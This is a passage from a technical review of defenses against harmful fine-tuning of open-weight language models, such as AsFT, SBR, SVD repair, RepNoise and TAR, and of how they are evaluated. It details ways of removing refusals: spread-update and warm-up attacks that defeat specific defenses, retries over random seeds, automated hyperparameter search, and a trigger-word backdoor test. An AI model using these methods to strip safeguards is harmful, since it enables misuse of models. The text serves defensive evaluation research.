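where A and B are vectors. Normally training adjusts both. Lu and colleagues instead drew A at random, froze it, and trained only B on harmful data. They did this with eight random choices of A, and the harmful score passed 65 every time. The eight resulting updates were almost perpendicular to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.01.

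Their explanation starts from the gradient with respect to B, which is (∇_W L)A. This gradient is zero only if A lies in the null space of ∇_W L, and a random vector almost never does, so some first step nearly always lowers the harmful loss. They acknowledge that this guarantees only the first step. The evidence that training can complete the attack comes from the eight runs.

The rank-one restriction is looser than it sounds. B has one trainable number for every output of a weight matrix, which adds up to about 1.4 million over the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The runs also used no defense. They are strong evidence against a defense that blocks a short, fixed list of harmful directions. They are weaker evidence against SafeGrad, which recalculates the direction at each step, and weakest against an anchor that penalizes nearly all directions at once.

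Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, propose such an anchor. They subtract the weights of the base model from those of its safety-trained version and call the difference d the alignment direction. They then split each update into a part along d and a remainder, and penalize the remainder:

$$C=d\,(d^{\top}d)^{-1}d^{\top},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert (I-C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2$$

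Yang and colleagues chose d because models tolerated movement along it unusually well. Llama-2 stayed safe about 13 times as far along d as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They call this a "narrow safety basin", a safe region that is long in the direction of d and narrow in the harmful direction.

If d is the whole weight difference written as one long vector, only movement along a single line is unpenalized, and AsFT comes very close to a plain distance penalty. The updates from harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B had an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with d, so they are almost entirely orthogonal to it and the penalty on them is almost exactly λ‖ΔW‖². If d were instead an invertible square matrix, C would be the identity and the penalty would vanish.

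Yang and colleagues take the small cosine as evidence that harm lies in the directions perpendicular to d. But their random directions were also nearly perpendicular to d (cosine 0.0085), and the earlier research they build on found that models stay safe under moderate random perturbations, so the perpendicular space must contain many harmless directions. Movement along alignment directions is not reliably safe either. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) projected fine-tuning updates onto the leading directions of the alignment update. Compared with random projections that kept equal energy, this made models trained on useful data more useful and models trained on harmful data more harmful. The paper concludes that these directions reflect learning in general.

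An ablation in *AsFT* penalizes movement along d instead of movement perpendicular to it, and harmful scores then stay high for every λ. This isn't a matched control, because it restricts one direction and leaves all the others free. A better control would penalize movement perpendicular to a random direction. If that protected refusal as well as AsFT does, the benefit of AsFT would come from keeping updates small.

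In the default test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 LoRA on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. AsFT reduced the harmful score from 17.6 to 4.0 when the ordinary task was classifying news, and from 56.0 to 14.4 when it was school mathematics. They also varied the learning rate, the amount of data and the source of the harmful examples, raised the harmful share to 60%, and tried two jailbreaks. They report that AsFT remained effective in all these tests, but they did not test an attack designed to get around the penalty.

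A comparison in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) fits the idea that AsFT mostly limits the size of the update. Kim, Won and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content, then measured accuracy and the average success rate of harmful requests, made directly or through three kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Harmful success, ordinary training | Harmful success, AsFT | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, AsFT |
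|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% | 5.3% | 41.2% | 19.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% | 0.9% | 45.9% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% | 4.8% | 69.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% | 3.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% |

AsFT greatly reduced accuracy on the first three models, and on Gemma it barely improved safety. It seems to have had little restraining effect on Qwen. Yang and colleagues had found that accuracy rose slightly on the same task with LoRA, so the loss probably depends on the training setup. Kim and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

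*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) found that gradients under AsFT still pushed the model away from safety across layers, on both harmful and harmless data, much as they do in undefended training. One would expect this from a penalty that reduces how far the weights move without changing their direction.

The rival method, WSR-Tune, aims to make safety easier to isolate before protecting it. Kim and colleagues record a layer's inputs on harmful prompts and refusals, find the directions in which those inputs vary most, and rewrite the layer's weights in terms of these directions. They then freeze the 10% of the new coefficients that matter most for the safety loss and train the rest. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests succeeded 6.9% of the time after mathematics training, and accuracy was 39.0%. Freezing important weights without changing the coordinates gave a 9.2% success rate and 40.4% accuracy,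 so most of the safety improvement over ordinary training came from the freeze and a smaller part from the new coordinates. The main experiments use ordinary data, so they don't test how well the method withstands harmful fine-tuning.

### Holding hidden states in place

A defender might anchor the model's computation instead of its weights, since the weights affect safety only through that computation. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) observed that the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues drifts during fine-tuning. Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty that constrains how strongly each training example's hidden state projects onto that direction. They found that this reduced the drift and the accompanying loss of safety, although the basic version also limited performance.

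ProCon constrains one direction out of several thousand in each hidden state, which may be enough for some models but not others. Lee and colleagues tried to repair attacked models by adding the original refusal direction back into their hidden states. On Llama-3.1-8B, this brought refusal back to 37% at best, compared with 92% before the attack. On Qwen2.5-14B, one setting reached 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless prompts, none of which it had refused before.

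They also compared transplanting the original model's full hidden state into the attacked model with transplanting only the main direction in which the two models' states differed. On Llama and Yi-1.5-9B, the single direction recovered at most 39% as much refusal as the full state. On OLMo-2-13B, it recovered 89% as much at one layer and just as much at another. A one-direction anchor has a better chance of working on a model like OLMo-2-13B, though nobody in these studies tested one on that model against harmful fine-tuning.

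Constraining whole hidden states did not preserve safety in a test by Lu and colleagues. They penalized the distance between the current and original models' hidden states across all layers, again training on 500 harmful examples. Between steps 120 and 480, the average drift stayed at about 35, below the drift from ordinary film-review training, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. They present this as evidence against Vaccine and T-Vaccine, two defenses based on the idea that drifting hidden states destroy safety. The experiment tests only that idea, because Vaccine simulates drift during safety training and does not impose this penalty during fine-tuning. Vaccine itself did poorly in their main comparison, with an average harmful score of 63.

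### Anchoring the last hidden state

Lu and colleagues conclude that an anchor should hold the model at a point that every computation has to pass through. A language model scores each possible next token t by multiplying the final hidden state h by a vector w_t belonging to that token:

$$\text{Score}(t)=h^{\top}w_t$$

If neither h nor the token vectors change, the probabilities of the next token cannot change either, whatever has happened in the layers below. This is the reasoning behind Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), their penalty on drift in the final hidden states of a few harmful prompts:

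$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_{\theta}(x_k)-h_{\theta_0}(x_k)\rVert_2^2$$

The x_k are the K anchor prompts, and h is the hidden state at the last token of each. The main experiments used λ = 50 and K = 8, with the prompts drawn at random from a pool of 24.

The lower layers can still change in any way that preserves those eight vectors, and the penalty doesn't directly constrain hidden states on other prompts. Even on the anchor prompts, SBR fixes only the hidden state at the position from which the model produces the first token of its response, so later tokens could change. The argument also holds only if the token vectors stay fixed, because someone able to train them could alter the output without changing h.

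SBR's protection for other harmful requests thus depends on whether the anchors' effect spreads to them. Lu and colleagues found that 100 unseen harmful queries were closer to an anchor than 100 benign ones, with average squared distances of 2.5 and 6.8. But the benign queries were all film-review tasks, which differ from harmful questions in format as well as in harmfulness. The paper does not include a matched control with harmless questions as anchors, which would show whether harmfulness matters here.

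The spread seems to happen, at least under the attacks tried. The table gives harmful scores for Llama-3.1-8B after 20 epochs on 1,000 examples. DeepAlign, the strongest competitor, keeps the probabilities of the first few output tokens close to those of the original model.

| Harmful share of data | No defense | Lisa | DeepAlign | SBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.9 | 52.0 | 21.5 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 67.8 | 52.5 | 25.9 | 5.8 |
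| 20% | 71.9 | 57.7 | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| 30% | 74.3 | 60.6 | 33.3 | 7.3 |

With SBR, the harmful score was between 5 and 7 on Qwen2.5-7B and between 4 and 10 on Gemma-1.1-7B over the same range. Llama's average performance on four ordinary tasks was 78.2 with SBR and 78.1 without a defense. The harmful score also stayed low when Lu and colleagues extended training to 50 epochs. A single anchor prompt was enough to lower it to about 6, and they checked this by repeating the runs three times with randomly chosen anchors.

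To test whether the last layer was the right place for the anchor, they applied the same kind of penalty at other depths of Llama's 32 layers. The harmful score was 76.8 with the anchor at layer 2 and 55.9 at layer 30, and it fell to 5.8 only at layer 32. They attribute the failures to the layers above the anchor, which can rebuild a harmful response from an unchanged hidden state, much as in the freezing experiments by Lee and colleagues.

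The strength of the penalty may explain part of the difference. Hidden states in models of this kind usually grow larger with depth, so the same λ may constrain earlier layers less, and a fairer ablation would tune λ separately for each layer. The penalty in the earlier drift test may also have failed partly because it was weak. It covered all layers with λ at 0.5, and SBR itself protected the model poorly when λ was 5 or less, though the two values are not directly comparable.

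Lu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the anchor prompts or the penalty. Such a test would be easy to set up, since an appendix lists the full pool of 24 prompts. An informed attacker could look for training data that separates other harmful requests from the anchors, or target the later part of the response, where the penalty has no direct effect.

Their backdoor experiment comes closest to the first of these. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests normally but to comply when the request ended with a trigger word. The anchors didn't contain the trigger, so the model could in principle have satisfied the penalty on them and still complied with triggered requests. But the harmful score on triggered requests was only 4.7 with SBR, compared with 65.7 without a defense. This is encouraging evidence that the anchors also preserve refusals on prompts that differ from them.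 However, the experiment used one trigger and about 50 triggered examples and didn't tune the attack against SBR, and the later tokens of the response remain untested.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider can also let the training finish and then undo part of it. Lee and colleagues studied a defender who has the original and fine-tuned weights but has never seen the training data. For each weight matrix, this defender can calculate the update ΔW and decompose it into simple rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

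$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

The repair subtracts the first two pieces, called the top two singular directions, and keeps the rest. It assumes that harmful fine-tuning concentrates its effect in a few large changes.

Lee and colleagues' first results supported the guess. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with three epochs of LoRA on the attention matrices only. Wherever the attack had worked, removing the top two directions restored refusal to between 76% and 100%, and on three of the four models it was always 100%. Removing two random directions never raised refusal above 26%. However, random directions carry less of the update, so the difference could come from which directions were removed or from how much of the update was removed. Removing the top two directions also worked on two other sets of harmful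 requests and caused hardly any needless refusals.

Two ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair on Llama. Lee and colleagues measured the repair relative to the refusal rate before the attack, where 1 means full recovery. Applying LoRA to all seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer, not just the four in attention, lowered this figure from 0.99 to 0.74. Training that wider adapter for eight epochs lowered it to 0.35.

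Longer training concentrated the update slightly more in its top two directions, which held about half of its energy (its squared size) after one epoch and 60% after eight. But the whole update grew so much that the part left after the repair was roughly three times as large after eight epochs as after one. A rule that removes a fixed number of directions does so regardless of how much damage the others can do.

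Lee and colleagues then designed an attack against the repair. They added a term to the training loss that discourages any one direction from dominating the update. The resulting update was spread almost evenly over all the directions available to the adapter, with only 15% of its energy in the top two. The refusal rate was 0% to 2% before the repair and 0% after it, and Llama-Guard still rated 94% to 98% of responses unsafe. The update's average size was less than half that of an ordinary five-epoch attack, which is further evidence that distance from the original weights is a poor guide to safety.

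A more literal adaptive attack was much less effective. The attacker periodically deleted the two largest directions from the update during training, so that the model would have to learn to comply without them. Only two of the three runs removed refusal, and the repair then restored it to 72% and 94%. If Lee and colleagues had tried only this attack, the repair would have looked fairly robust to an informed attacker.

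### Projection, shrinkage and detection

Safe LoRA, a published repair, uses the difference V between the safety-trained and base weights, much as AsFT does, but applies it after training. Lee and colleagues built a version of it for Llama-3.1-8B that replaces each update ΔW with CΔW, where

$$C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\sigma_1(V)^2}$$

and σ₁(V) is the largest singular value of V. This keeps the part of the update that lies along V's strongest direction and shrinks the rest. At full strength it left only 8% to 17% of the update's original size.

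Any repair that removes so much of an update might restore refusal, so they added a control that scaled each update down to its size after projection, without changing its direction. Another control projected the updates onto a random subspace. The table shows refusal after each repair. In the columns, "wide" means LoRA on all seven kinds of matrix for five epochs, and "narrow" means LoRA on only the attention matrices for three epochs. "Spread" is the attack that distributes its update, and "deletion" is the attack that removes its own largest directions.

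| Repair | Wide | Narrow | Spread | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–6% |
| Projection | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Equal shrinkage | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Random subspace | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% | 94–96% |

Against the two ordinary attacks, the projection clearly beat equal shrinkage, so the alignment direction seems to carry some useful information there. Against both adaptive attacks, plain shrinkage did just as well. (The random subspace left 42% to 46% of the update's size, so it is not a matched control for the projection.)

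The projection's success against the spread attack does not show that it is robust, because Lee and colleagues designed that attack to defeat the removal of two directions. An attacker who expected the projection or the shrinkage would prepare differently, perhaps with a larger update. Shrinking an update to a tenth of its size also moves the model most of the way back to its starting point, so an honest customer would presumably lose much of what the training had achieved.

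Removing singular directions also undoes some of the gains from fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues measured this loss on nine adapters trained on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples, removing only as many directions as each needed to recover its refusals. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they assigned to the reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their own answers overlapped with the reference answers. The number of directions to remove varied between adapters, and the statistics the researchers tried did not predict it.

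A provider could tolerate an unreliable repair if it knew when the repair had failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector that measures how evenly an update spreads over its directions, using the participation ratio

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^4}$$

which is 1 when one direction carries everything and equals the number of directions when all carry the same amount. They divided it by the LoRA rank and set the alarm threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, allowing at most 5% false alarms. The repair had failed on 14 of the attacks they examined, meaning that it restored less than 80% of the original refusal rate. The detector flagged 3 of the 14.

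All three were spread attacks, which scored 0.97, while no harmless fine-tune scored above 0.55. Lee and colleagues tried to disguise the spread attack by weakening its added term, but it still scored at least 0.80. Of the eleven failures the detector missed, ten were ordinary attacks with wider adapters, most often trained for longer, and one was a deletion attack. The updates from these eleven attacks looked no different from those of harmless fine-tuning by this measure. A provider relying on it would therefore catch an attacker who had studied the repair but miss one who had only trained for a few more epochs.

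## Changing the learning rate, optimizer, random seed and number of steps

An attacker can train for a few more epochs, choose another learning rate or run the same attack again without knowing anything about the defense. These small changes have overturned published results. Most of the evidence comes from defenses that developers build into the weights before release, not from localized anchors, so it is more relevant to testing an anchor than to locating refusal.

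### How each setting can matter

When researchers tune a defense against one attack, they also tune it to that attack's settings. Suppose a defense surrounds the released weights with a region in which the model keeps refusing harmful requests. An attack with a low learning rate may end inside that region, while the same number of larger steps would leave it. But steps that are too large can destroy the model's ability to write sensible text, so a higher rate does not always help the attacker.

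To avoid such damage, many training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. A schedule then holds the rate constant or lowers it, often along a cosine curve. A defense that makes the first few steps unstable may stop an attacker who starts at the peak learning rate but not one who uses a warm-up.

The optimizer can matter because some defenses work by shrinking the gradients on harmful data. In plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times smaller gives a step ten times smaller. AdamW instead moves each weight by

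$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. (AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which the formula leaves out.) If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink together and the step stays almost the same size. In theory, then, a defense could slow one optimizer a great deal and the other hardly at all.

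The random seed matters because an attacker can try several. If an attack succeeds in a proportion p of runs, an attacker who tries n seeds succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each fine-tuning run independently has a 30% chance of breaking the defense, an attacker who tries five seeds has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A researcher who tries only one seed has a 70% chance of seeing the defense hold. Because the attacker can keep the best model, the worst result for the defender matters more than the average.

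More steps give the attacker more chances to get around the defense. For example, the distance penalty that Lu and colleagues tested looked effective early in the run but had failed by the end.

### The defenses that Qi and colleagues re-evaluated

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) published the first thorough re-evaluation of this kind, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They chose two defenses, RepNoise and TAR, partly because both papers clearly described the kind of attacker each defense was meant to resist.

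Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the information that a model needs to answer harmful questions. RepNoise trains the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term preserves ordinary abilities, the second makes harmful answers less probable, and the third pushes the model's hidden states on harmful text toward random noise at every layer. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The main tests used three learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.00008, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that higher rates can break the defense. RepNoise is also sensitive to its own settings. When they ran it for more epochs, the resulting model was easy to attack.

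Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. TAR rehearses attacks while building the defense. In each round, it fine-tunes the current model on harmful data for a number of steps, measures how well the defense has survived, and adjusts the original weights to improve the result. The objective is

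$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where the expectation is an average over the simulated attacks. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a long attack would be very expensive. TAR uses an approximation: it calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

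Tamirisa and colleagues first used an L_TR that rewarded a high loss for the attacker. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply during the first few simulated steps, but the attack then recovered. They replaced it with an L_TR that makes the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible, which worked throughout the simulated attack.

TAR's main version is meant to prevent attackers from getting weapons-related knowledge from a model, so its results concern knowledge more than refusal. The test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for such knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues describe tests against up to 26 "adversaries", most of which are different fine-tuning settings, and give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable attack budget. Qi and colleagues quote larger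 figures, 28 adversaries and 5,000 steps, presumably from another version of the paper.

### Running the same attacks again

The published RepNoise code presented the attack data in a fixed order and always chose the most probable next token when testing the model, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, keeping the original model, code, dataset and other settings.

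They did the same for three of the original TAR attacks. The TAR code was set to shuffle the data, but a later step could undo the shuffling or override the chosen seed, so they shuffled the dataset beforehand. The table compares the published results with the most successful of the five new runs. For TAR, it gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions.

| Defense and attack | Published result | Most successful of five attacks |
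|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, learning rate 0.00006 or 0.00008 | More than 90% of harmful questions refused | Almost as harmful as the undefended model |
| TAR, batches of 32, constant rate | Near chance (25%) | Above 60% |
| TAR, batches of 64, constant rate | About 45% | Above 60% |
| TAR, batches of 64, 30-step warm-up | Near chance (25%) | Above 60% |

An accuracy above 60% is close to what Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored before TAR. The published figures all fell within the range of the five new runs, so nothing suggests that the original researchers misreported them. But each published figure came from a single run, results varied widely between runs, and for most of these attacks the published run favored the defense. The published TAR results also suggest that single runs were fragile, since doubling the batch size raised accuracy from chance to 45%.

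Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks with their own code, based on Hugging Face's widely used trainer. The attacks became more consistent against both defenses, and RepNoise gave no more protection than the undefended model had. One likely reason is that the original RepNoise attack code mistakenly calculated the loss over every token, including the question and the meaningless padding that makes examples equally long, while the new code trained only on the responses. However, the new RepNoise tests also sampled the model's responses at random, which could have raised the harmfulness scores somewhat by itself.

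Both defense teams discussed the work with Qi and colleagues. The TAR team came closest to replying when it released a second version of its model in October 2024, after Qi and colleagues had finished evaluating the first. The team had found biology text in the data meant to preserve unrelated abilities, and removed it. Changing the wording around a question no longer exposed the model's knowledge, as it had with the first version. At the TAR team's request, Qi and colleagues report most of their results for the new model, including those in the table, so the update did not fix the sensitivity to seeds. The published figures may come from the earlier model, which slightly complicates the comparison.

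Averaging results across attacks can hide such failures even when researchers have found them. Tamirisa and colleagues observed that switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA largely defeated TAR, but only 2 of their 28 adversaries used LoRA, and the main results gave the mean over all 28. If those two attacks had raised accuracy from 25% to 65% and the other 26 had done nothing, the mean would have risen by less than three points, even though an attacker who knew the individual results would use LoRA.

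### Starting the attack more gently

Qi and colleagues repeated an attack with new seeds, without considering the defense. They also investigated why some attacks on TAR failed and used what they found to choose better settings.

Plots of the loss and gradient size during two of the original attacks showed very large gradients in the first few steps, along with a sudden jump in the loss. The researchers suspected that these early updates were breaking the model, and that most of TAR's protection came from this instability. If so, an attacker could get past the protection by making the first steps smaller.

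One of the original attacks had a warm-up of 30 steps. A modified version extended the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, but kept the same peak rate of 0.00002, data and total number of steps. At step 10, the rate was therefore a tenth of its peak instead of a third. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy in run after run.

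This supports their explanation but doesn't quite prove it. AdamW limits how much a large gradient can enlarge a step, so the large gradients may be more a symptom of the instability than its cause. They also changed the warm-up and the decay together. While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that one version of their loss protected the model only at the start of an attack, and they changed the loss for that reason. The finished model still seems to have a form of this weakness, but none of the schedules they tested exposed it.

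The 100-step warm-up is a better example of an adaptive attack than it would seem from the defense's code or formulas alone. Qi and colleagues had a reason to try it, which saved them from searching through every combination of settings, although warm-ups are standard practice and an attacker might have chosen this one by luck.

### The limited attacker behind each defense

Zloczower and colleagues argue that this kind of weakness comes from how researchers design defenses. They sort fifteen defenses into four templates by training objective. Each template starts with an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which rewards refusing harmful requests and handling harmless ones well. In the table, L_h is the loss on harmful responses and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks.

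| Template | Objective | The attacker it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\mathcal{L}_c$ | Changes the model by no more than a set amount | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}-\beta\mathcal{L}_h+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}$ | Has to work with the hidden states present at release | RepNoise |
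| Look-ahead | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda R(\theta')$ | Trains much as the developer's short simulation does | TAR, Booster |
| Coupling | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ | Cannot gain harmful behavior without losing ability | SEAM, SDD |

In the first row, δ is a disturbance to the weights or hidden states, and Δ is the set of disturbances that the developer trains against. R_purge removes useful structure from hidden states on harmful text. In the third row, θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack, which may last only one step. R penalizes whatever the developer does not want in those weights. L_couple ties progress on harmful data to worse performance on ordinary data.

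The templates help a tester decide what to try. Against a defense that relies on a basin, the tester can take larger steps or more of them, and against one that simulates only a short attack, the tester can run a longer one. The boundaries between templates are loose, though. For example, Zloczower and colleagues list the defense AntiDote under the first template in their table but discuss it under the third in the text.

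They argue more broadly that enough training will move the model outside whatever region the defense covers. Stated this way, the claim is almost true by definition, since an attacker with unlimited resources could train a new model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude that attacker for this reason. A defense that made an attack take a thousand times as much training would still be valuable, so it is more useful to ask how much extra training a defense makes necessary.

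### Six defenses under a longer attack

Zloczower and colleagues applied each of six defenses to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The defenses were Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning from the first template, Booster and CTRAP from the third, and SDD from the fourth. SAM-unlearning originally removed biology knowledge, and the researchers adapted it to harmful requests, so its results are weaker evidence about the published method.

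The researchers fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, using rank-16 LoRA and AdamW. Each run lasted three epochs with a batch size of eight, or 3,375 steps. They repeated the attack at peak learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. At 21 points in each run, they measured general ability and gave the model 1,000 new harmful prompts. The StrongREJECT classifier scored the responses from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be for the harmful request.

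All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release, with an average increase of 0.372 and a range from 0.022 to 0.520. Most of them started near zero, and even a trivial rise counts as an increase, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model reached 0.528. After that much training, having a defense made almost no difference, and neither did the choice of defense.

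Other combinations kept some of their protection. Vaccine on Llama-2 went from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate. Some models lost general ability as they became more harmful, which would make them less useful to an attacker.

VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception, with a score that never rose above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. This defense divides the safety examples into those that a trial attack makes the model forget and those it does not, then trains the model to withstand small weight changes, focusing more on the group it handles worse. The defense also lowered Zephyr's general ability, which was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary model. VAA held up much less well on Qwen3, where its score peaked at 0.363 at the highest learning rate.

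Each of the 84 runs used a single seed. That is enough to show that an attack can succeed, but an attack that failed might succeed with another seed, so the exception is less certain than the failures. The reruns of RepNoise and TAR showed how much results can change between seeds. Zloczower and colleagues also say that VAA might fail on Zephyr under a longer attack.

In most runs in *A Few Steps Further*, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, after about as much training as it took for the undefended model, so many of the defenses delayed the rise little or not at all. The paper's title suggests defenses that hold at first and then fail, which only partly fits these measurements.

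The effect of the number of steps is also hard to isolate in this experiment. The warm-up lasted 337 steps, so the learning rate was still rising during the early measurements, and an attacker planning a short run would have used a shorter warm-up. Each step in the first epoch also added eight new harmful examples. Only the second and third epochs show the effect of training longer on the same data, and by then many models had already become much more harmful.

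The study did not test TAR or any defense from the second template, such as RepNoise, and it did not vary the optimizer or the dataset. Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack simple so that nobody could attribute the failures to an unusually clever attacker.

### Searching for the best attack on each model

If the right settings differ from one model to another, a tester can search for them automatically. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit for this. For each pair of a model and an attack, a program called Optuna runs 40 trials, using the results so far to choose promising settings for the next one. The table lists the settings it could vary.

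| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | Three options |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |

The search is set up to maximize the StrongREJECT score. Hossain and colleagues then keep only those of the 40 trials that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth, and take the highest score among them. Every fine-tuning attack used the AdamW optimizer, a batch size of 16 and 1,350 training examples.

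They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Eight of the attacks involved fine-tuning, two of them on harmless text. The ninth changes the model's internal representation of the prompt and used fixed settings, because searching for better ones would have taken too much compute. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Shorter searches on two larger models gave similar scores of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

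The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already defended. TAR did best, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The worst score for CRL, a defense that groups the model's representations of harmful prompts together, was 0.87, compared with 0.88 without it.

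Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. One of these four, RSN-Tune, is the closest in the benchmark to a localized anchor. It finds neurons that are consistently active on harmful requests, excludes those that also matter for ordinary tasks, and trains the rest so that the model refuses. Its failure is weak evidence about localization, because Hossain and colleagues could not reproduce its benefits even against harmless fine-tuning, with either their own version or the original code.

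The paper does not compare searched attacks with fixed ones on the same defended models, so we can't tell how much of this came from the search. The nearest substitute is a set of checks that Hossain and colleagues ran to see whether their versions of the defenses worked at all. Booster, which trains a model so that one harmful step reduces the harmful loss as little as possible, passed its check on Llama-2-7B. A LoRA attack scored 0.18 on the undefended model and 0.03 on the defended one. But 0.18 is a low score for an attack on a model with no defense. The searched LoRA attack averaged 0.81 across the 21 models in the main experiment. The comparison isn't exact, since the models and data differed, but it suggests that a weak attack can make almost any defense look effective.

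Hossain and colleagues tested how the attacker's strength affects the measured durability of Booster and a version of TAR. They weakened the LoRA attack by allowing at most 64 steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. They tuned the defenses against the strongest attack they could find within those limits, then searched for new attacks on the tuned defenses. Against the weakened attack, tuning reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they lifted the limits, every version of both defenses had a score of at least 0.82. Booster on Qwen3 therefore withstood an attacker who adapted to it only while the limits applied. Since the stronger attack had both more steps and a higher proportion of harmful data, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

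A search over settings is also a limited kind of adaptation. The program's only information about the defense is the scores it gets, and the options in the table do not include a warm-up, which Qi and colleagues found so effective against TAR. Forty trials may miss a narrow range of settings that works, and they cannot find a method that isn't among the options. The search is therefore a much better test than one fixed attack, but it doesn't test the model against someone trying to exploit its particular defense.

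### Does the optimizer make a difference?

There is little direct evidence on this. Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdamW, then another 70 in which the search could also choose plain stochastic gradient descent or the memory-saving optimizer AdaFactor. The best scores were around 0.63 both times, and AdamW still produced the strongest attacks.

That supports AdamW as a default for attacking an ordinary model. It has less bearing on defended models, because the model tested had no defense to interact with the optimizer. Including three optimizers in the search also left fewer of the 70 trials for each. A fair test of the theory about shrinking gradients would use several optimizers, each with its own search, to attack a model defended with Booster.

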